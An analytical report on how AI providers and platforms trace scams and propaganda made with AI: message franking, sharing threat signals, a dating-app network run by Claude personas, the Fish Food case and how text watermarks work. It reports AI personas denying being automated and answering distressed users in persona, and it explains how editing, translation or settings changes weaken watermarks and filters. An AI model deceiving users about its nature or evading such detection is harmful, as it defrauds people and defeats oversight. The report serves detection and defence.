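4. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends Facebook $M$, $N$, $R$ and $c$. Facebook recomputes $T$ from the first two, then uses $K$ to check $R$. A match means that the reported message is the one the sender's device sent, in that context.

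The recipient can't alter the text, because a different $M$ would give a different $T$, which Facebook never stamped. Without step 3, the sender could attach a bad tag so that the recipient could read the message but not report it. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) note in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* that Facebook's first design had a flaw in this second protection.

Franking reduces privacy. Encrypted messaging is normally deniable, meaning that nobody can later prove cryptographically who wrote what. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation methods, points out that franking removes this deniability with respect to the moderator, but not with respect to third parties who lack the moderator's key. The remaining deniability limits what a company can do with a verified report. Meta can verify that a scammer sent a particular message, but if it passes the message to OpenAI, OpenAI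 has to trust Meta about who sent it.

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted systems, notes that not every encrypted service has franking. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) describes franking as known to be in Messenger and "probably" in WhatsApp. Outsiders therefore can't say whether WhatsApp used franking to verify any reports in the Cambodian case.

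### What franking and reports leave out

Ordinary franking verifies messages one at a time, so a reporter can mislead by leaving some out. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, omitting one of Alice's messages makes Bob appear to mock her loss, when he was answering something else. Timestamps don't fully solve this, because they can't show whether Bob had received Alice's latest message when he wrote his own.

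They propose that the service keep four counters for each two-person conversation, tracking how many messages each person has sent and received. Each time a message goes out or arrives, the service raises the relevant counter and issues a stamped receipt with the current counts. A reporter can still choose which messages to reveal, but the receipts show the moderator the order of those messages and how many are missing between them. The service learns nothing about what the missing messages contain.

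Even a perfect transcript proves only that an account sent certain words. It doesn't show whether the job offer was fake or who sent the messages. In a scam compound, the sender could be a worker acting under threat of violence.

A more basic limit is that somebody has to file a report. Victims who still believe in the job or the relationship have no reason to, and others may be too ashamed. By the time a "Wrong Number" victim understood what had happened, the WhatsApp chat might have been over for weeks, and the messages demanding money would have been on Telegram. A user can send WhatsApp screenshots of those Telegram messages, but WhatsApp can't verify them because it never stamped the messages.

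The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging apps to let their users exchange encrypted messages with users of other services. *Interoperable Symmetric Message Franking* (Ortega Pérez, Ristenpart and Len, 2025) describes a version of message franking for this setting. The recipient can choose which service to report to, and there are protections in case one of the two services misbehaves. The design covers a message that travels from one service to another. If a scammer asks the victim to open Telegram and start again there, that is a separate conversation, and the stamps from the first one don't carry over.

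### Passing signals between companies

Neither OpenAI nor Meta can follow a scam from end to end, so leads from one can be valuable to the other, and the two companies have exchanged them. In 2024, OpenAI told Meta about accounts that were translating and generating scam messages. According to Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024), that lead started Meta's investigation of a new compound in Cambodia that was targeting people in Japanese and Chinese. In the Cambodian case that OpenAI published in July 2026, WhatsApp provided the lead, and OpenAI afterwards passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities.

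The companies usually say they share "indicators" or "threat signals" without listing them. Four obvious kinds are web domains, phone numbers, account identifiers and samples of text, and their usefulness depends on who receives them. Domains are the simplest, since any company can block a link to a fake trading site. Companies can use phone numbers and email addresses to match accounts across services. In a hacking case from October 2025, OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

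Text samples are much more useful when WhatsApp sends them to OpenAI than when OpenAI sends them to WhatsApp. If WhatsApp shares a scam message that a user reported, OpenAI can search whatever conversations it has kept for the same wording and perhaps find the account that produced it. If OpenAI shares a message that ChatGPT wrote, WhatsApp can't search private chats for it and can compare it only with messages that users have reported and with unencrypted material such as group names.

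Much of this exchange seems to happen directly between two companies. There are also several wider bodies:

- **Tech Against Scams** began in May 2024 with the crypto firms Coinbase, Kraken, Ripple and Gemini, the dating company Match Group, Meta, and the nonprofit Global Anti-Scam Organization, as The Record reported. Its members cover the stages where scammers often meet victims and collect the money, but that list includes no company whose main business is AI models.
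- **The Global Signal Exchange**, which Google launched in 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, pools signals such as the addresses of scam websites.
- **The Frontier Model Forum**, an association of leading AI developers that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, has an information-sharing agreement among its members. It concentrates on risks specific to advanced AI, so a list of scammers' phone numbers is not an obvious fit.

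Companies can also pass information to police. In March 2026, Meta shared data with the Royal Thai Police and disabled 150,000 accounts in an operation that involved 11 countries and led to 21 arrests.

The law restricts what companies can share. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a phone number or account identifier that relates to a person is personal data. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate reason to share it, but the company must share no more than necessary. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications services from voluntarily disclosing the content of users' messages, with some exceptions. It is looser about other account records when the recipient is a private company. Its application to chatbot conversations is less settled. Identifiers are therefore probably easier to share than conversations, even though conversations are often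 an AI provider's best evidence.

Sharing information could raise competition law concerns because many of these companies are rivals, and an agreement to refuse the same customers could amount to a boycott. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns. A list of malicious domains resembles what they had in mind. A shared blacklist of customers would be harder to defend, particularly if companies had to follow it.

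### Wider sharing and wrong accusations

David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, argued in Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) that platforms and police can disrupt scam networks faster together than alone. "Wrong Number" supports him, at least on detection. Anyone who combined OpenAI's translated conversations, WhatsApp's phone numbers and an exchange's payment records could have followed the scam from the first text to the deposit, which no single company could do.

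It is less clear how much this reduces the harm. Meta removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups in a similar operation with the Thai police in December 2025, three months before the one that took down 150,000. The increase could reflect better detection or centers replacing what they lose. We can't tell which from account counts, and I haven't seen a published estimate of how much money any of these exchanges saved.

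The main objection is that a wrong accusation spreads as easily as a correct one. OpenAI says that much of the threat activity it sees involves requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. WhatsApp treats a new account as more suspicious if known abusers have used the same network, which makes sense but also puts other people on that network under suspicion. The Cambodian scammers' story about a malicious competitor was a lie, but false reporting does happen, and WhatsApp checks for coordination among people who report an account that didn't contact them first.

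There are few published figures on errors. WhatsApp reported restoring 23 accounts in India out of 303 appeals in one month, or about 8%, according to 91mobiles. This isn't the rate of wrongful bans, since most banned users may never appeal and WhatsApp itself decides the appeals. If WhatsApp had already passed one of those 23 phone numbers to other companies, restoring the account would not undo any action those companies had taken based on the number.

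Sharing can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose WhatsApp bans an account by mistake and tells OpenAI, which bans the same person's ChatGPT account because of the tip. A crypto exchange that hears from both companies might think they had reached the same conclusion independently. To avoid this, a company sharing a signal would need to include its origin and the reason for suspicion, and tell the recipients if it later reversed its judgment.

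It also helps if the recipient treats the signal as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. The published Cambodian cases appear to have worked this way. A lead from OpenAI in 2024 and one from WhatsApp in 2026 each started an investigation at the other company, which could check the suspicion against its own records. Such investigations take staff time and would be hard to do for millions of accounts.

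## A dating-app network whose deception showed in no single exchange

In the Cambodian cases, OpenAI and WhatsApp each lacked messages that the other had, but an AI provider can have trouble recognizing a deception even when it holds nearly all the messages. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a China-based app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-15001. Over two weeks in April 2026, the company counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

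Anthropic received the personas' conversations, but the claim that the personas were human appeared in the apps' advertising, and the charges appeared on their payment screens.

### How the apps worked

Users in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell which was which. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app. The studio therefore earned money from the conversation and didn't need a final demand like Date Bait's "kill".

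The operator prompted the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The studio's other software invented likes and profile visitors, and played pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The studio built its apps to mislead the app stores. One interface component switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The studio also varied the names in its code so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the apps, and it could hide the in-app browser that sent payments to outside processors.

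### Several models and some real people

Claude handled the autonomous conversations. A small model from another company suggested short replies for the human workers, scored faces for attractiveness, and moderated photos and voice. An image-editing model made the personas' pictures.

The humans were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call and social media follow. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes them as hired mainly for video calls, which Claude couldn't make. A live call or a genuine follow-back reassured users that the app was authentic.

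Even the workers' chats were partly automated. The small model offered three possible replies and the worker tapped one, which pre-empted any reply Claude was generating. This suggests Claude answered when a worker didn't, although Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. If so, a user could confirm by video that a match was a real person and later receive replies written by Claude.

The company behind the small model would have seen requests for flirtatious one-liners and face scores, the image provider would have seen portraits, and the payment processors would have seen people buying coins. An honest dating or companion business could generate any of this activity. Anthropic saw the largest share of it and passed relevant findings to the other AI companies and to Apple and Google.

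Anthropic describes the studio's use of several providers as deliberate, but the studio may not have been trying to keep each of them ignorant. A small model is usually cheaper for short suggestions, and Claude doesn't produce images, so ordinary cost-cutting could have led to much the same arrangement.

### What 2.36 million messages amount to

Anthropic attributes roughly 2.36 million messages to the Claude personas in those two weeks. That averages at most about 94 messages per person and 502 per persona, because Anthropic gives the numbers of people (25,000) and personas (4,700) as minimums. It doesn't say whether the total includes the users' side of the conversations.

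This averages at most about seven messages a day for each person and 36 for each persona. Neither rate is strange, since a keen texter can easily send 36 messages in a day. Use probably also varies a lot, with many users writing a few lines and a small number writing hundreds.

The total is more striking. It averages about two messages a second, day and night, which is too many for one person's private correspondence. But that shows only that a business was involved, and honest companion apps are businesses too. The studio also spread its traffic over many throwaway accounts, mostly through resellers, so Anthropic had to link the accounts before it could see the total.

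### The same prompt in an honest app

According to Anthropic, the studio's software sent Claude a system prompt (standing instructions) that looked like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion deployment. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

A prompt can be ordinary even if it forbids the model to admit that it is automated. Someone who has chosen an AI companion may want it to stay in character, so an honest developer might write a similar instruction. Whether the instruction maintains a fiction or deceives the user depends on whether the user knew, before the first message, that they would be talking to an AI.

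Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers this situation. It applies to developers who build on Anthropic's API and to the people who use their products. An archived version prohibits using outputs to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they aren't. A classifier that scores one exchange can't reliably enforce that rule, because the exchange may contain nothing about how the developer advertised the app.

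In a small number of sampled cases, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still answered in persona. A provider could search for such reasoning, but the search would also turn up distressed users of honest companion apps.

Anthropic probably learned about the app-store tricks from the studio's coding work, since it cites the studio's developer documentation and the studio had used Claude to help build the apps. The dating conversations would not have contained this evidence. Date Bait's operators similarly exposed themselves by having ChatGPT prepare their daily reports. If the studio had written its software with another company's model, Anthropic might have had little besides the chats.

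### Telling it apart from a companion app

Romance, paid extras and heavy use wouldn't distinguish the deceptive network from apps that openly offer artificial partners, which share many of its features. Gizmodo's *I Went on a Date With an AI Chatbot* describes EVA AI, whose users can text dozens of chatbots through an interface resembling a dating app. EVA AI was also introducing video calls with its AI characters. *On The Current Status Of AI Dating* explains that Replika, another companion app, sells a subscription and a separate currency for virtual clothes and other items.

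The number of personas is only slightly more helpful. A catalog of 4,700 is much larger than EVA AI's dozens, but a platform where users create their own characters could have far more.

Users' questions might be better evidence of deception. If people think they are on a human dating app, many will probably suggest meeting, ask for a video call or ask whether they are talking to a bot. People sometimes ask the same things when an app says they are talking to an AI, so a single question proves little. A provider would need to compare how often these questions came up with the rate on apps it knew were honest about using AI, and check whether the personas consistently denied being automated. Anthropic gives no such comparison for GTG-15001.

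A provider could also look for one prompt template behind many supposedly unrelated apps. An honest supplier might run 20 brands, but it would have less reason to hide their common ownership behind throwaway accounts. This evidence is weaker against a Chinese studio. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the studio would have a motive to disguise its accounts even if it told users that its apps used AI.

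The most useful fact is how the app describes its profiles to users. If the customer had named the app, an employee of the provider could open it and check this in a few minutes. That would be sensible before any ban, since most companion apps are presumably honest and even a fairly accurate automated test would flag some of the honest ones. The check wouldn't work for anonymous traffic that arrives through a reseller.

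### The Telegram romance-scam bot

Anthropic describes GTG-15001 as related to a case from the previous year, a Telegram bot covered in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several AI models to people running romance scams. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies, and used other companies' models to generate images. Most of the bot's own messages were in Chinese, and it supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

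The bot's users were the scammers rather than their targets, so Anthropic would have lacked the automatic record of targets' responses that it had with the dating apps.

The lead came from an independent researcher. Frank on Fraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT* described a Telegram channel with over 81,000 members, where the bot provided models from Anthropic and OpenAI for free. The scammers' requests were visible in the channel, and Frank on Fraud (2025) published slides that include requests to compliment somebody, swap a face and generate a picture showing that the sender had been in hospital.

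One user wanted to translate a Chinese note to a man called Peter. The writer told him to rest more because overwork would raise his blood pressure, said his daughter was beautiful, and looked forward to going to the supermarket with him. Anyone in a long-distance relationship might send a note like that. According to the slides, scammers use AI "in a very similar way everyone else does".

A request for a fake hospital photo is more suspicious, but it would have gone to an image model. Claude's specialty was sympathetic text, probably the least incriminating part of the service. A visitor to the channel could see the different requests together, along with the advertising aimed at scammers, but no single model provider would have seen all of that in its own traffic.

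Anthropic says that GTG-15001 operated at a much larger scale than the bot, which may be true of the number of messages. But the published figures count targets for the dating apps (at least 25,000) and users for the bot (10,000). Each user may have been writing to several targets, so the bot could have reached more people, although some users may have had no targets.

Other vendors sell similar help as business software. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), based partly on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, found that little-known companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into tools for scam operations. It examined two sets of tools, the 007TG suite and KT Smart Translation. A model provider serving a translation tool might see only a software company whose customers translate large numbers of chats.

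### A controlled test of AI and human partners

Anthropic had no comparison group in the dating-app case, so we can't tell whether Claude was better than a person at winning trust. The 46% and 18% compliance figures come from a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, which did have a comparison group.

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university. Four took part only in a pilot and ten of the remaining 32 withdrew, which left 22. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while GPT-4o handled jobs such as summarizing the chats.

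Both partners followed a seven-day agenda adapted from scam playbooks. The AI pretended to be ill on the fourth day to gain sympathy. On the fifth day it mentioned helping a friend with a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to install the app. To make the AI seem human, the researchers' software split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and took it offline at night.

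The volunteers reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human partner ($p = 0.004$), and the AI's overall trust score was also higher ($p = 0.007$). The differences in the reliability and online trust scores were not statistically significant. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI.

The evidence for a difference in compliance is weaker. The percentages correspond to ten of the 22 volunteers installing the AI's app and four installing the human's. If all four also installed the AI's app, an exact test for paired answers gives a $p$-value of about 0.03. If one of them did not, the value is about 0.07. The human partners recommended a different app, a puzzle game, so the result may partly reflect how appealing each app sounded and how well each partner had prepared the request.

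The researchers then tested whether the agent would admit to being an AI. They asked versions running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions, such as whether it was a bot, asking each question 20 times per model. The agent did not admit it in any of the 300 attempts. One line in the prompt telling it not to reveal that it was an AI was enough to prevent an admission. These models are now old, but the GTG-15001 personas were still staying in character in 2026.

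When the researchers disclosed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight bias. Hindsight could explain why the volunteers felt certain but not why they chose correctly, so they must have noticed real differences. This makes it more plausible that users' suspicions, which the dating-app studio was tracking, would be useful to a provider.

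### What the safety filters flagged

Gressel and colleagues tested moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues. Romance-baiting is a scam that builds a relationship before steering the victim into a fake investment. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and three human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers also generated 250 dialogues of each of three other kinds for comparison. The table gives the share of dialogues in which at least one message triggered the tool.

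| Dialogues | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's 18.8% flag rate, all of it false positives, overstates how often individual turns were flagged. Each dialogue had 30 to 50 turns a day for seven days, and one flag among those 210 to 350 turns was enough for the dialogue to count. If flags occurred independently, that is roughly one flag for every 1,000 to 1,700 turns.

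OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance dialogues and only one ordinary conversation, though the stated reasons were wrong. Longer dialogues have more chances to trigger a filter, so this difference is weak evidence that flags could serve as a warning sign unless the ordinary conversations were about as long.

Stricter filters would probably flag more affectionate people without identifying the scammers among them. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those dialogues contained threats and demands. Message filters are still worth having for such scams, but they work only when the text contains something objectionable.

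Gressel and colleagues recommend analyzing whole conversations for patterns such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. This should help when one model conducts the whole scam, but it would help less when a human specialist takes over for the payment stage or when an app charges for the messages themselves.

The experiment can't show how well a provider would do by examining accounts, because the filters scored messages without any account history, payment details or links to other customers. The test also left out prompts like the ones that gave the researchers' own agent its objectives and daily agenda. Someone who read a week of those prompts could see a plan to build trust and then ask for a favor. The control group consisted of ordinary conversations, so the experiment didn't test whether any method could separate romance-baiting from an honest companion app.

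Anthropic eventually identified GTG-15001, so a wider investigation can succeed where message filters would probably fail. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention, but most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which it often disrupts through general checks for account abuse. The first clue may therefore have had nothing to do with dating.

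## Tracing political posts from the model to social media: the "Fish Food" case

Propaganda is usually easier to trace than a dating chat because most of it has to be public to work. A provider that still has the text its model produced can search social media for the same words. OpenAI did this in a case it called "Fish Food" and published in February 2026.

OpenAI had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, which The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* describes as a pro-Kremlin media outlet. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The ChatGPT users, at least some of whom were likely in Russia, typically prompted in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these posts appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also asked for batches of short English comments, which appeared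 on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

### How investigators match outputs to posts

OpenAI says it used open-source techniques, meaning searches of public material, but gives no details. The basic procedure is probably simple. An investigator searches X or Telegram for a distinctive phrase from the suspect account's outputs and compares any matching post with the full output. The investigator then looks at what else the posting account has published and who reposts it, which can lead to more text to check.

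Dates also matter because if a post is older than the output, the user may have copied it into ChatGPT, perhaps for translation. In a separate OpenAI case about an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, the output clearly came first. A Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on October 26, and it appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist.

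One match on a short, generic comment is weak evidence, since many people might write much the same sentence. Several matches from one batch are far more convincing. The main Fish Food user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, which can't plausibly be a coincidence. OpenAI also found four comments from one batch on four Telegram accounts. Two of these posts quoted the other two, as if one channel were picking up another's point, but the same ChatGPT user had generated both texts.

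In August 2025, the user pasted in an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked the model for comments about it. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar. Three of the comments then appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. In this case, OpenAI had the source article, the request and the published result.

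Investigators can also link accounts to a network when those accounts never posted the model's text, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to a group of Chinese ChatGPT users because they reposted a tweet one of those users had generated, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. The accounts were also new and had few or no followers. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, though OpenAI had more reason than usual to blame someone because the false claims were about its own product.

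### How the text reached the posters

OpenAI could not establish how the Fish Food comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. The people who generated the comments may also have run the accounts, or Rybar may have supplied text to somebody else's network or paid account owners to post it. The accounts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated, which fits any of these explanations.

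One hint is that the main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts and a network of amplifiers. But the list was a sales pitch, so it may be exaggerated. X could probably narrow the possibilities down by checking whether the six accounts logged in from the same devices or network addresses.

Investigators can find where a text was posted and still misjudge how it got there. When OpenAI first wrote about the Russian operation "Stop News" in 2024, it had found the operation's material on British websites that seemed to have "information partnerships" with it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others showed the partnerships were likely fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the sites to add content without the administrators' knowledge.

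### Why OpenAI credits follower counts

The most-viewed of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views on X, and the least-viewed had 57. In late January 2026, the accounts that posted them had over 600,000 and 827 followers, respectively. OpenAI concluded that the difference in views was more likely due to follower counts than to AI having written the tweets.

This seems right. All the tweets came from one prompt, so AI authorship can't explain why one did so much better than another. But the comparison includes no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether AI text spreads better or worse than human text. Comparing each account's ChatGPT posts with its other posts would come closer to showing this.

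Follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views, either. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views. That was roughly one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 14 or 15 on the smaller account.

Follower counts probably matter less on services that mostly recommend posts from strangers. A TikTok channel in the Stop News case had about 1,900 followers, yet its most popular video got 63,300 views and its least popular got 87. The channel's following is unlikely to explain most of that gap, but the topic, the editing or luck with TikTok's recommendations might.

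OpenAI's broader point, that distribution matters more than AI authorship, has some later support. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, among the campaigns it disrupted in October 2026, those placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social accounts. In Fish Food, ChatGPT could supply large amounts of fluent English, but Rybar would have had to find the 600,000 followers elsewhere.

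### Edited and translated text

OpenAI did not find the seventh tweet. It may never have been posted, or it may have been edited, deleted or sent to a private group that OpenAI couldn't search.

Small edits can defeat a search for the exact text. In another Russian case, "No Bell", a ChatGPT user wrote articles about African politics. A news website in Ghana published one of them without its em-dashes, which left a garbled sentence. Readers often take em-dashes as a sign of AI writing, and the user sometimes asked for text without them. An investigator can still search for a phrase that contained no dash, but a thorough rewrite would leave no original phrase to find.

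OpenAI could also search for the articles by byline, because many were credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin". He supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no record of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. It found 53 articles under his name. A byline search works even if an editor has heavily changed the text, but it can't show which articles ChatGPT helped to write.

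Translation makes a post harder to trace mainly when the operators use another company's tool, because the published version may not share a single phrase with anything in OpenAI's records. If they translate the post in ChatGPT, OpenAI has the final wording.

Professional editing has a similar effect. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polling and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. One resulting Telegram post matched Claude's output and had about 2,000 views, but Anthropic found no other exact matches for it. The news agency RIA Novosti ran slightly different headlines. Elsewhere, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text word for word.

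Another of the four users wrote on-screen tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for a state broadcaster. Anthropic confirmed that this material aired at least once. A ticker line may appear for only a few seconds, and ordinary web searches don't cover it.

Anthropic couldn't determine what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. That would require a complete archive of what they published and a way to recognize Claude's text after editing, so the exact matches give only a minimum. Unlike in the Fish Food case, the outlets already had audiences, so the users didn't need borrowed accounts to be seen.

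### Audio and video

The Stop News operators often had ChatGPT write a video script from a long Russian text and translate it into French. An AI-generated newsreader, made with another company's tool, presented some of the scripts on YouTube and TikTok. A web search for the script would miss such a video unless someone had transcribed it.

Text can change between ChatGPT and the published post. One video caption had "ces" (these) where ChatGPT's translation had "ses" (his or her). The two words sound the same in French, so OpenAI inferred that somebody had produced the caption from the audio without proofreading it. Errors like this don't prevent a match if the investigator already has the right video, but finding the video is most of the work.

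The Bangladeshi fake-news operation was even harder to trace. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. The operator's program produced these in batches of a fixed size, which comes to at least 100 batches, or an average of three to four for each of his 29 Claude accounts. The program then put the stories into cloud folders for conversion to audio and video, and the operator planned to show the results in livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

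Anthropic found matching videos on all three services but not the channels behind the full output, which isn't surprising. A livestream can disappear once it ends. YouTube keeps a scheduled video private until its release date, so a search on the day of the ban would have missed any videos the operator had scheduled for the following month.

Anthropic had fairly good figures for what the operator generated but poor ones for what he published. Rotating accounts did not hide the videos, but it made the generated material harder to count because Anthropic had to recognize the same batches across 29 accounts.

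### Seventy news sites behind one Claude account

The network run by the French advertising agency LKM Company, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, published much more and was easier to map. It consisted of about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. Anthropic attributed at least 8,913 articles to the network, an average of about 127 per site.

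The agency registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them behind a single deployment, roughly one installation that served all the sites. Once an investigator has tied one site to a Claude account, a shared deployment can reveal the rest, so there was little need to match thousands of articles one by one, which would have been slow. Anthropic gave the deployment's identifier to other companies so that they could make the same connection.

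The prompts were also distinctive. Each asked for JSON, a format that other software can read easily, with formatted HTML, exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the site. Anthropic can look for this template in a new account, as it can for the Bangladeshi program's fixed batches, even if the topic, language and political slant have all changed. The agency did vary the slant, rewriting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

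Outsiders could see that near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda appeared within three minutes of each other. The agency had adjusted only the tone of each for its region. Close timing or shared hosting alone would prove little, because honest news sites also publish the same wire story within minutes of one another, and thousands of unrelated sites may use one hosting company. But these sites shared a deployment, claimed to be independent newsrooms and credited their articles to reporters who didn't exist.

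This evidence identified the agency but not its customers. Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, and notes that 318 of the articles were about Congo, but that is under 4% of the total. The network's followers on X are better evidence, because the vast majority of the fake personas among them in the first weeks had ties to Congo.

OpenAI had less evidence about Rybar's posts. Anyone can look up a website's domain registration and often its hosting, but only X can see the login records of an X account. A provider investigating posts on another company's platform therefore depends much more on their wording.

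### How a text watermark works

A watermark could let investigators recognize a model's text without a copy to compare it with. It is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see but the provider can test for with a secret key.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally picks each word at random from several plausible candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. With a watermark, a key and the few preceding words determine the outcome of the random choice. Someone with the key can then check whether the words match those outcomes more often than they would by chance.

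A simplified version of SynthID-Text shows how the test works:

1. The model draws two candidate words from its usual probabilities.
2. A function of the key, the preceding words and the candidate gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. The model uses the candidate with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.

In ordinary text, about half the words score 1. In watermarked text, the chosen word scores 1 three quarters of the time if the two candidates differ, and half the time if they are the same word. If $c$ is the probability that both draws produce the same word, the expected score is

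$$\frac{c}{2} + \frac{3(1-c)}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-c}{4}.$$

When only one word fits, as in "2 + 2 = 4", $c$ is close to 1 and the watermark can barely influence which word is chosen. Factual passages and code therefore carry a weaker watermark than a chatty opinion piece.

The detector averages the scores over $n$ words. In unmarked text, that average has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so the watermark shifts it by about $(1-c)\sqrt{n}/2$ standard deviations. If $c = 0.5$, a watermarked 400-word article scores about 5 standard deviations above the unmarked average, and only about one in several million unmarked articles would score that high. A watermarked 40-word tweet scores only about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, as would about one in 18 unmarked tweets. Real systems run many rounds of this contest for each word and can work with less text, but short posts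 are still harder to detect.

An investigator who already suspected the six Fish Food accounts could pool their tweets. Six 40-word tweets would give a shift of about 3.9 standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence. But the investigator would first need some other reason to group those accounts.

### What editing does to it

Changing a word spoils that word's score and those of the next few words, because the function depends on the preceding words. If the function uses the four preceding words, randomly replacing 10% of the words leaves about 59% of the scores intact ($0.9^5$), and the 400-word article drops from 5 standard deviations to about 3. Replacing 30% leaves 17% intact, and the article falls below 1 standard deviation. This fits Anthropic's description that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely and a full rewrite will.

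Removing em-dashes would therefore do little to weaken a watermark. Taking ten of them out of a 400-word article affects about 40 words, which removes perhaps a tenth of the signal. The same edit would interfere more with a search for the exact text. The watermark might also survive the article being read aloud, if somebody transcribed it accurately. Translating the text with another company's tool would destroy the watermark, because that replaces every word.

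A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a human wrote the whole original. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark can also flag text that Claude only proofread, which the law exempts, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a visible label. Anthropic says that light proofreading may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A mark on a political post is poor evidence of deception, since many honest writers use AI for translation and editing.

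The watermark also contains nothing about the user or the chat. When OpenAI matched the Fish Food tweets against its records, it knew which account had generated them. An outside researcher could have used a watermark only to identify which company to ask, and would have needed a detector for each company because each has its own key.

### Who uses watermarks in 2026

All of this came too late for Fish Food. The main driver has been the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

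Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text that customers get through its API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the current models and many older ones as producing marked text. For some of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. An operator with a custom script can change the temperature in one line.

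*What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's SynthID covers text from the Gemini app and website. OpenAI did not list text among its marked outputs when Southern wrote in August, but in October it said it would watermark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). The regional limit could matter for influence operations. Russian users already need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, so if OpenAI determines location by network address, they could avoid the watermark by choosing a server outside the EU. Operators can also use a model that doesn't watermark its text.

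### Labels on images and video

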